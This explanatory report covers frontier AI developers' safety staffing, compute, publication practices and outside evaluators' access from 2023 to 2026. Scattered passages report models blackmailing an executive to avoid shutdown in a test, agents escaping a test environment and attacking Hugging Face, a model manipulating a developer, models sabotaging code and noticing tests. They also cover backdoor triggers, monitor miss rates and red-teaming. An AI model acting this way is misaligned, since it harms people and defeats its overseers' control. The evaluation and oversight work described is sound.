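In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. The count included about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, called it a rough estimate, and Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, points out that it had no clear definition of safety work. An engineer who builds a filter against questions about bioweapons might count as safety staff at one company and product staff at another.

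*A layman friendly summary of alignment research* gives a worldwide total of about 1,250 safety researchers in 2025. Together, the two figures would put about 30% of them at the four companies, but the counts come from different years and may not cover the same jobs. Such totals also involve a lot of guesswork. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, for example, relies on a guess about what fraction of each non-technical organisation's staff worked on AI safety. A critic asked why its count included Google DeepMind but left out Anthropic and OpenAI. These numbers do not show that most safety researchers work for developers. The companies have a clearer advantage in computing power and access to the models.

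The best figure for safety's share of computing power comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* that the company counted work as capability research if it served safety and capability equally, so the true share could be higher. The figure also covers only one week, and Anthropic classified the work itself.

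Six per cent is far below what some researchers want. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. But 6% could still be a large sum. Anthropic reports $7.33 billion of spending on computing in the draft prospectus for its stock market listing, according to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* in The Indian Express. If half of that went to research, 6% of that half would be about $220 million. Anthropic does not give its spending on safety research in the prospectus, but it warns investors that safety competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people.

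Researchers outside the companies often depend on them for models. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) examined 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference on language technology. They found that 87 used a pretrained model, and that companies had produced nearly all of those models. Aitken and colleagues say this doesn't prove that industry has captured the field. But this dependence means that a developer can affect outside research by deciding what to release.

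### What companies and universities publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared the research output of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities. They searched a research database for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with terms such as "language model" in the title or abstract, and added research from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites. This gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI.

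Strauss and colleagues then searched for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", and used an OpenAI model to discard papers that weren't about safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. The model sorted each one into one of eight categories. For most of the comparisons, the researchers divided credit by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

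Safety research made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities' papers. The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing. University researchers did most of the work on ethics and bias, including why a model might treat people differently depending on their race or income. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

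Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers, not just the safety papers, for words linked to high-stakes uses and risks. After adjusting for authorship, they found 67 such papers out of 1,527 from companies (4%) and 217 out of 3,578 from universities (6%).

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
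| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and flattery | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

None of the papers on behaviour examined addiction to chatbots or users forming relationships with them, although families had already sued Character.ai over both. Strauss and colleagues blame this gap on commercial incentives and a philosophy that treats the model itself as the main source of danger. The companies hold the records of how people use their products, which could be evidence against them in court.

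That explanation is plausible, but the 4% figure is weak evidence for it, because university researchers, who have no chatbot to sell, reached only 6%. Their low figure could be due to a lack of data, since only the companies have the full records, or to a shared habit of studying models in the laboratory. The search terms were also crude. Any paper that mentioned finance in its abstract could match, and only 18% of the finance papers were about safety. A study of the advice a chatbot gives to patients might not match if its abstract lacked words such as "hospital" and "clinician".

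A more basic problem with publication counts is that nobody outside the companies knows how much research they did. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke had a Google model sort the titles of 378 posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's safety share appeared to fall steadily, but a reader then pointed out that the count had missed many safety posts that Anthropic puts on a separate website. Another reader observed that none of the companies publishes most of its work on making language models more capable. A company could therefore raise its apparent safety share by keeping more of its non-safety research secret.

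Counts of papers and citations can also miss important documents. Strauss and colleagues found that their data seemed to omit an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations. Their total for all of the company's papers was 17,709 citations. They excluded system cards, where developers report many of their tests on new models.

### Unpublished work and publication review

Current and former staff agree that developers keep some safety research to themselves, but disagree about how much and why. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a blog post that gathers their accounts, quotes Calvin French-Owen, who left OpenAI in 2025. He wrote that many people there worked on safety, mainly on practical problems such as self-harm and abuse, and that most of this work went unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company published most of its research on existential risk, but acknowledged that colleagues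 might face more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when he wanted to draw attention to such risks.

A former OpenAI policy researcher said that getting approval had become harder, especially for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution. A rule like that would hold back the findings outsiders most need, because a company can usually describe a new danger before it knows how to fix it. The rule could still sound sensible to a manager who wants useful research.

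Google DeepMind's restrictions were more formal. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required authors to persuade several staff members before publishing. Former researchers said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Two Anthropic researchers described a looser system, in which teams could generally publish but had to decide whether a paper was worth the effort. One said in 2023 that Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even when it hurt the company commercially, though it did not publish everything.

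Companies can have good reasons not to publish some of this work. A detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards could help someone misuse the model. Routine engineering may not merit a paper, and a team rushing to finish a release may not have time to write one. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that these reasons may explain most unpublished work, and nothing in the staff accounts contradicts that. But a company can give the same reasons for suppressing an embarrassing result, and outsiders can't check them without seeing the research.

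The best-known dispute over an unwelcome paper happened at Google in 2020, before the chatbot boom. Managers asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on AI ethics, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru objected and soon left the company. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work. The paper still came out in 2021, as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, but Google's other researchers had seen that they might lose their jobs in a similar dispute.

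### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led it. OpenAI promised to give the team, over those four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023.

OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had in 2023, though people often misremember this as a fifth of all its computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 20,600, which would have been 1.2% of the 2025 total. The promise may have been larger if "secured", the word OpenAI used, included chips it had ordered but not yet received.

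Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a Fortune report that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the computing power it was promised. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left that month, and Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not publish how it divided its computing power, so nobody outside the company could have checked whether it was keeping its promise while the team existed.

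OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since:

- In July 2024 it moved Aleksander Mądry, who led the Preparedness team on catastrophic risks, to work on AI reasoning.
- In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned and gave limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons.
- By April 2025 Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had also left the role. OpenAI said it had spread preparedness work across several teams.
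- In July 2026 its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged the management of safety and research.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts, which agree that senior staff in different groups were responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI said these staff reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin was concerned that no single team could now see all the risks together.

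These frequent changes make it hard to hold anyone at OpenAI to an earlier promise. One former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised". The changes don't prove that OpenAI did less safety research, since the company kept hiring for safety, and researchers who work closely with the people training a model may find problems sooner. The company's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 made some staff more worried about speaking up. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a breach of trust.

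### Meta's studies of its users

Meta studied what its social media products did to people after release, the kind of research Strauss and colleagues found missing in AI. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal slides that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. One from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. It also said that on every problem in the survey except body image, 11 of the 12, more of the girls who struggled thought Instagram helped than thought it made things worse.

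A survey like this records what teenagers believe about Instagram but can't show what caused their problems. A later Meta study, Project Mercury, was closer to an experiment. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The public learned of the study about five years later, in November 2025, from court papers filed by American school districts suing Meta. The districts alleged that Meta ended the project and kept the result private. Meta said it had stopped because the method was flawed. That could be true, since participants knew they had given up Facebook and might have expected to feel better, but Meta could still have published the study and described its flaws.

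In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect some messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised staff about findings on teenagers. Meta called the messages routine legal advice and said nobody had deleted any findings. In March 2026 juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta in cases about harm to young users, though neither jury was deciding whether the company had suppressed Project Mercury. Meta disputed both verdicts.

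Companies may also have learned from the leak that studying their own users is risky. The slide Haugen copied existed only because Meta had asked girls about Instagram. Wagner described the same incentive to avoid research among chemical manufacturers, and AI developers face it whenever they consider studying how chatbots affect people.

### Bad news that developers have published

AI developers do publish alarming results about their own products, sometimes on the day of release. In April 2025, OpenAI reported in the system card for o3 that the model gave false answers to 33% of a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for its older o1 model. The result made o3, which customers were paying for, look less reliable than the model it replaced.

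Two months later Anthropic published a test in which a model managed a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, and it knew of no such case in real use. The test shows that these models could resort to blackmail under pressure, but it doesn't measure how often they would do so in ordinary office work.

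In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI didn't compare them with similar people who weren't using ChatGPT, so the estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT made them better or worse. OpenAI released the estimate two months after the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued the company.

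Developers published more about their internal systems in 2026. In September OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and said it would publish such reports regularly, according to Soni. According to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus that AI models might resist shutdown or conceal information, and the company said models had sabotaged code and assisted fraud in its controlled tests.

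The companies are willing to publish many kinds of bad news. They most readily report what a model does in an artificial test, especially when rival models do the same. Such behavior harms no identifiable customer, and reporting it can help a company that sells itself on safety argue that the danger is real. The research can still be good science. Outsiders see much less about how a product affects people over months of use, which tests a company decided not to run, and whether its researchers objected to a release.

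Even a precise number can be impossible to interpret without the company's records. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported that a monitor checked more than a billion decisions by its internal AI agents in August 2026 and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them.

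The low rate of blocking could mean that the agents rarely did anything dangerous, or that the monitor missed a lot. If one decision in 50,000 was harmful, the monitor could have caught them all, with a few false alarms. If the true rate was one in 10,000, it would have missed at least 79% of the harmful decisions, even if it never blocked a harmless one. Both cases would produce the figure Anthropic published. To tell them apart, somebody would have to examine a random sample of the decisions the monitor allowed, and Anthropic holds those records.

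## Who may test AI models, and on what terms, 2023 to 2026

An outsider would need Anthropic's own records to find out whether the company's monitor misses dangerous actions. Other safety questions require much less access, and anyone with a chatbot account can answer some of them. Developers decide who gets further access, and they can also close accounts.

### Seven kinds of access

| Access | A safety question that nobody can settle without it |
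|---|---|
| Public queries | How does the product respond to an ordinary user who mentions suicide? |
| Queries with safeguards removed | Could the model help with a cyberattack if somebody got past its filters? |
| Visible reasoning | Did the model write that it suspected a test before it failed one? |
| Fine-tuning | How much extra training would bring out an ability that the model doesn't normally show? |
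| Weights and internal activity | Does some unknown phrase set off hidden behaviour? |
| Training records | Did the developer train the model on the questions in this test? |
| Unreleased models | Is the model safe enough to release? |

Suppose a researcher asks a public chatbot to break into a practice network, and it refuses. She has learned that the safeguards worked this time, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. To find that out, she needs the developer to switch off the filters and give her a version not trained to refuse.

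If that version tries and fails, it may lack the skill or may have held back. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a researcher who can read it may find that the model suspected it was being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made it harder to predict how they would behave in real use.

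A model's written reasoning can leave things out, so the researcher might also fine-tune the model (train it further on her own examples). If the missing skill then appears, the earlier failure was misleading. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper limit on what a model can do.

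Hidden behaviour is much harder to find with queries alone. If a particular three-word sequence triggers it and the model has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are a trillion possible sequences. A researcher who tried a million at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the trigger. With access to the weights, she can look for traces of the behaviour inside the model.

Training records can help too. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which teams looked for an objective hidden in a model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. The exercise doesn't show whether the successful team needed the weights, the training data or both.

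Access to unreleased models concerns when testers can examine a model, whatever the depth of their access. Testers who first see a model on launch day can't influence the decision to launch it. They also can't warn of harm the model might do while the developer is still testing it, as happened when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

Seeing deeper into a model helps researchers more in some tests than in others. Goyal and colleagues built automated auditors and varied how many queries each could make, how large a program it could use and how much of the target model it could see. When the auditors had to estimate how differently 1,650 small prediction programs treated two groups of people, more queries and larger auditing programs helped more than seeing inside the target did. Seeing inside was decisive in another task, where the auditors had to spot when a developer had replaced a model's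 real answer with its answer to a different input.

The programs in both tasks were tiny compared with a chatbot, so the results can't show how many extra queries would make up for a company's refusal to give deeper access to a frontier model. But they suggest that a company can sometimes offer more queries instead. This substitution is much more limited when the auditor is checking whether the company is cheating.

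### Terms of service

Testing a public chatbot for dangerous behaviour can break the rules for using it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Most of these companies' terms of service prohibited attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, whatever the reason. The companies wrote the rules to deter malicious users, but could also use them to close a researcher's account or sue her. Seed companies had a similar power over independent scientists through their user agreements.

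Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, while he was investigating whether the program plagiarised images. Midjourney gave him no warning or explanation, and lost subscriptions in such cases soon cost hundreds of dollars. Midjourney also warned in its terms that "we're going to come find You" if a user's deliberate copyright infringement cost it money.

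Some researchers responded by choosing milder subjects or sharing their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who withheld most details of the suspensions to protect the people involved. These conversations can't establish how common the problem was, and they could understate it because they didn't include researchers who had given up on the subject entirely. However, OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, and many people tested its models anyway.

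### Safe harbour and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" consisting of two promises from companies. The first was not to sue researchers who acted in good faith, in particular under American laws against hacking and bypassing copy protection. The second was not to penalise their accounts, and to offer a transparent appeal if an account was suspended. In return, researchers would leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A company can't waive criminal law, so the legal protection would cover only civil claims.

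Attackers could pose as researchers. This is not a serious problem for the first promise, since a court can examine afterwards what the person did. It is a bigger problem for the second, because a company has to decide whether to block an account while the suspicious activity is going on. The paper suggested letting universities or a public research body vet the researchers and issue them with traceable access keys. The companies would no longer choose who studied them, much as vehicle makers don't choose the Health Effects Institute's scientists. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that a company could still undermine this by working with only a few partners or leaving out its critics.

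More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. OpenAI had already read an early draft and extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research", though it left some doubt about what that covered. According to a summary published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Cohere allowed deliberate attacks on its system but did not explicitly promise not to sue. Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research, and kept the right to decide whether somebody was acting in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) repeated that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection, but it relied on the 2024 review, so it is weak evidence about what they did afterwards.

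Even protected researchers need somewhere to send their findings. In 2025, 34 authors proposed a shared system for reporting flaws in AI models. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a summary by two of them, Longpre and Appel, explains that many companies offered only an email address, and that researchers often told one developer about a flaw that also affected others. Under the proposal, a researcher would fill in a standard form covering the system, how to reproduce the flaw and how often it appears. A new coordination centre would send the report to every affected company and, after a delay for repairs, to the public. The group also wanted companies to pay rewards for safety flaws, since many existing schemes covered only security flaws, such as those that allow break-ins.

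The clearest change since then is that companies have given more access to people they select. OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers details of how their safeguards work and where they are weak, according to Charnock and colleagues. Both companies also let vetted security specialists use models with fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced one such model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, in August 2026, when AI models were refusing requests from many specialists. These programmes are useful, but they mainly serve people who want to use the model to protect software or do biology, and the developer can turn down anyone who wants to study the model itself.

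### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model could find security flaws unknown to a program's makers and write code to exploit them. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic's previous public model had found about 500 such flaws in open-source software, and the head of the company's attack-testing team said Mythos could find tens of thousands. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic argued that the software industry needed time to prepare before such abilities spread.

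Anthropic therefore gave the model to organisations that could repair important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 others. The company later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. None of the eleven is a university or an AI safety group, and their job was to find bugs in software, not to study the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model and published its results. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

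OpenAI gave similar reasons in September for limiting GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI planned to release Astra to the public with its advanced hacking abilities restricted. A small group of testers would get those abilities first, then more security specialists through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any tester is free to publish criticism.

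The security argument for both restrictions is strong. A model that writes working attacks would put people at risk if everyone could use it before the flaws it exploits were fixed, and AISI's results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos was unusually capable. But this only justifies limiting the number of users, not admitting only people who want to secure their own software. A few of the users could be qualified researchers with no stake in the product.

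A public version can also be a poor guide to the restricted one. Anthropic sells its current model in two forms, the widely available Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security, when Fable blocks a request about hacking or biology, an older Claude model answers, so a researcher who tests Fable on these subjects may partly be measuring the older model.

Governments have also restricted access. In June 2026 an American export order shut down some versions of Anthropic's Mythos (Constantin 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). The security companies Dragos and Cisco kept the preview version, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access. After months of talks, ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, when Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1.

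Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI before launch, although it gave the model to comparable American organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays this from the Financial Times and adds that Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. Two months later, AISI was again among the organisations that tested the next version before release. The omission now looks like an exception, but it shows that when testing is voluntary, even a government institute may not get to test a model before release.

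### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

The European Union has tried to set a minimum for outside testing. Developers can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show they comply with the EU's AI law. Signatories must give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but is much less specific about what evaluators should be able to see.

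Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels to make this clearer. They believe the levels match three standards that the Code calls "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods.

| | Level 1: best practice | Level 2: state of the art | Level 3: more innovative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries with safeguards off and reasoning visible | Also fine-tuning and the probability of each word | Also full internal activity and control over how fine-tuning works |
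| Information | Topics in the training data, details of safeguards, and statements about the company's own tests | Also the methods behind those tests | Also full test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Release decisions that depend on the results |

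Some of this comes directly from the Code, and some is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation. For example, they read the Code as requiring developers to give external evaluators the least restricted versions of a model, with visible reasoning, for monitoring after release. They infer that evaluators should probably get the same access before release, because the costs and security risks are similar. A developer could reply that a leak would do more commercial damage before launch than after it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about what the Code requires.

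Developers have sometimes fallen well short even of Level 1. In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, so a report that they found nothing alarming is weak evidence of safety.

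A Level 1 evaluator may also have to accept the company's word about its internal results. OpenAI, for instance, assured METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, that its own findings did not contradict METR's. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet tested a closed model with the deepest level of access. Since then, however, METR has worked at Anthropic with access close to an employee's.

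### Leaks, misuse, trade secrets and staff time

Recent events support some of developers' reasons for being careful about outside access. In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users got into Claude Mythos Preview, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also guessed the model's location from information leaked earlier, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

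Companies can reduce the danger by keeping the model on their own servers. Evaluators can then run approved tests through a controlled connection, or work in a secure room at the company, using temporary accounts that record what they do. Charnock and colleagues point out that auditors in other industries already work this way. These measures protect the model's weights better than they protect query access, which is what the Mythos group obtained. But Anthropic had invited about 200 organisations to use the model by the time it expanded Project Glasswing, so admitting a few vetted evaluators would have added little risk.

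Misuse is a more serious worry when the safeguards are off. A dishonest evaluator could use the model for an attack, and an honest one could lose control of it. AISI ran 122 tests on seven models in July 2026 and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Mythos 5, running without its safety filters, tried to manipulate a real software developer. But AI companies' own tests have gone wrong in similar ways, most seriously when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Keeping outsiders away would not have prevented that attack, and both the companies and outside evaluators need test environments that the models can't escape.

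Deeper access can also reveal trade secrets. An evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. An evaluator who tests models for several companies may accidentally carry useful knowledge between them. But paying customers can already extract some secrets from ordinary queries, as Goyal and colleagues note, and rivals can train their own models on the answers. So the extra risk from evaluators is smaller than it first appears, at least at the lower levels of access.

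A confidentiality agreement is the simplest protection for trade secrets. The evaluator can still publish her conclusions if the agreement covers only designs and methods of attack, but if it covers everything she learns, the company can veto publication.

Privacy-preserving tools could make such broad agreements less necessary. A secure enclave, which is a sealed area of a computer, lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a claim about its model without revealing the data behind the claim. These tools are promising but still awkward to use, and they need to become more efficient before they can routinely handle very large models.

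Evaluators need privacy too, because a developer that can read their test questions could train the next model to pass them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators' privacy has been particularly neglected. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. The company is preparing a system that would run the monitoring on records stored by the customer. This system could also help evaluators, if Anthropic lets them use it.

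The last objection is that supervising outsiders takes staff away from other work. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators and using standard terms, so that companies don't negotiate each test from scratch. That would reduce the paperwork but not the delay. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, and a 20-day evaluation would take four of those weeks. The company might also keep changing the model during that time, so the evaluators could be testing a version that nobody will use.

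### What open-weight models can show

Researchers can avoid most of these restrictions by studying open-weight models, which anyone can download. On their own computers, researchers can fine-tune such a model, examine its internal workings and attack it as often as they like without risking the loss of an account. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that much of the independent testing they knew of used Meta's Llama 2 for this reason. Much of the evidence that researchers find more problems when they have deeper access also comes from open-weight models.

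Developers keep some control even over open-weight models. Meta kept the right to withdraw permission to use Llama 2. A developer can also publish a model's weights but keep its training data secret, so researchers may be unable to check whether the data included their test questions.

Work on open models can also suggest what to look for in closed ones. Similar models often share flaws, so a successful attack on Llama is a good reason to try the same attack on Claude. But if it fails, the researcher may not know whether Claude is safer or whether a filter stopped the request. Finding hidden behaviour in Llama's weights doesn't show whether Claude has any, because another company trained Claude on different data. Researchers also can't use an open model to study a closed product's filters or records of users' conversations, which stay on the developer's servers.

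## Outside reviewers, dismissed researchers and new disclosure laws, 2025 to December 2026

Since 2025 a few outsiders have examined some of the records that developers keep on their own servers. The nonprofit METR has done much of this work. It reviews risk reports, in which a developer publishes its own tests of a model and judgement of the danger. In October 2025 METR published its first review of an Anthropic report, a pilot study of sabotage by the company's models.

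### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. An AI that could do researchers' jobs might advance work on weapons, or on more capable AI, faster than anyone could build safeguards. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. It treated AI research, the field it knew best, as an early indicator for all other fields of research.

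Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that they couldn't show the limits of its abilities. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that this survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

The reviewers had more information than the public did. Anthropic gave them the survey questions, an internal review of its report and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. They also had material from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

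The main survey question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was one in a thousand, so "unlikely" answers could not establish that the chance of crossing a danger threshold was very low.

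Five of the 16 employees initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic messaged them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Following up only on the worrying answers can correct those that were too pessimistic, but it misses any that were too reassuring. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

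The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told employees that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher danger level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered both the wording and the number of people surveyed minor problems. But 16 is a small sample, and if one in ten of Anthropic's researchers believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of that size would miss all of them about 19% of the time.

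METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

The argument also had a gap. Anthropic had tried to rule out an AI that could do all of the research, but progress could still become dangerously fast if AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

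Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this mostly on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone.

That was a sensible way to judge Opus 4.6, but it would not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model. METR began its official review on 6 March, after the launch, and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had built the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered.

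#### Corrections and a right of veto

METR published two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct two statements. One of the five employees had never directly answered the main question, even after the follow-up, so Anthropic could not accurately say that no participant thought the model met the threshold. The company had also left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements, which made the survey result sound stronger than it was.

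METR recommended the original version to readers because that version assessed the report as Anthropic had first presented it. METR said it expected both corrections, which does not prove that Anthropic made them. The corrections would have made the description of the survey more accurate without making the survey better evidence.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either version. It could also have removed sensitive information, though METR could have told readers if it did. Anthropic used neither power. METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. This gave METR some protection, but Anthropic could still have kept the criticisms private.

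### Anthropic's August report and METR's November findings

Anthropic's next risk report covered February to July 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence, partly because its best task-based tests could no longer measure the models' limits. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months.

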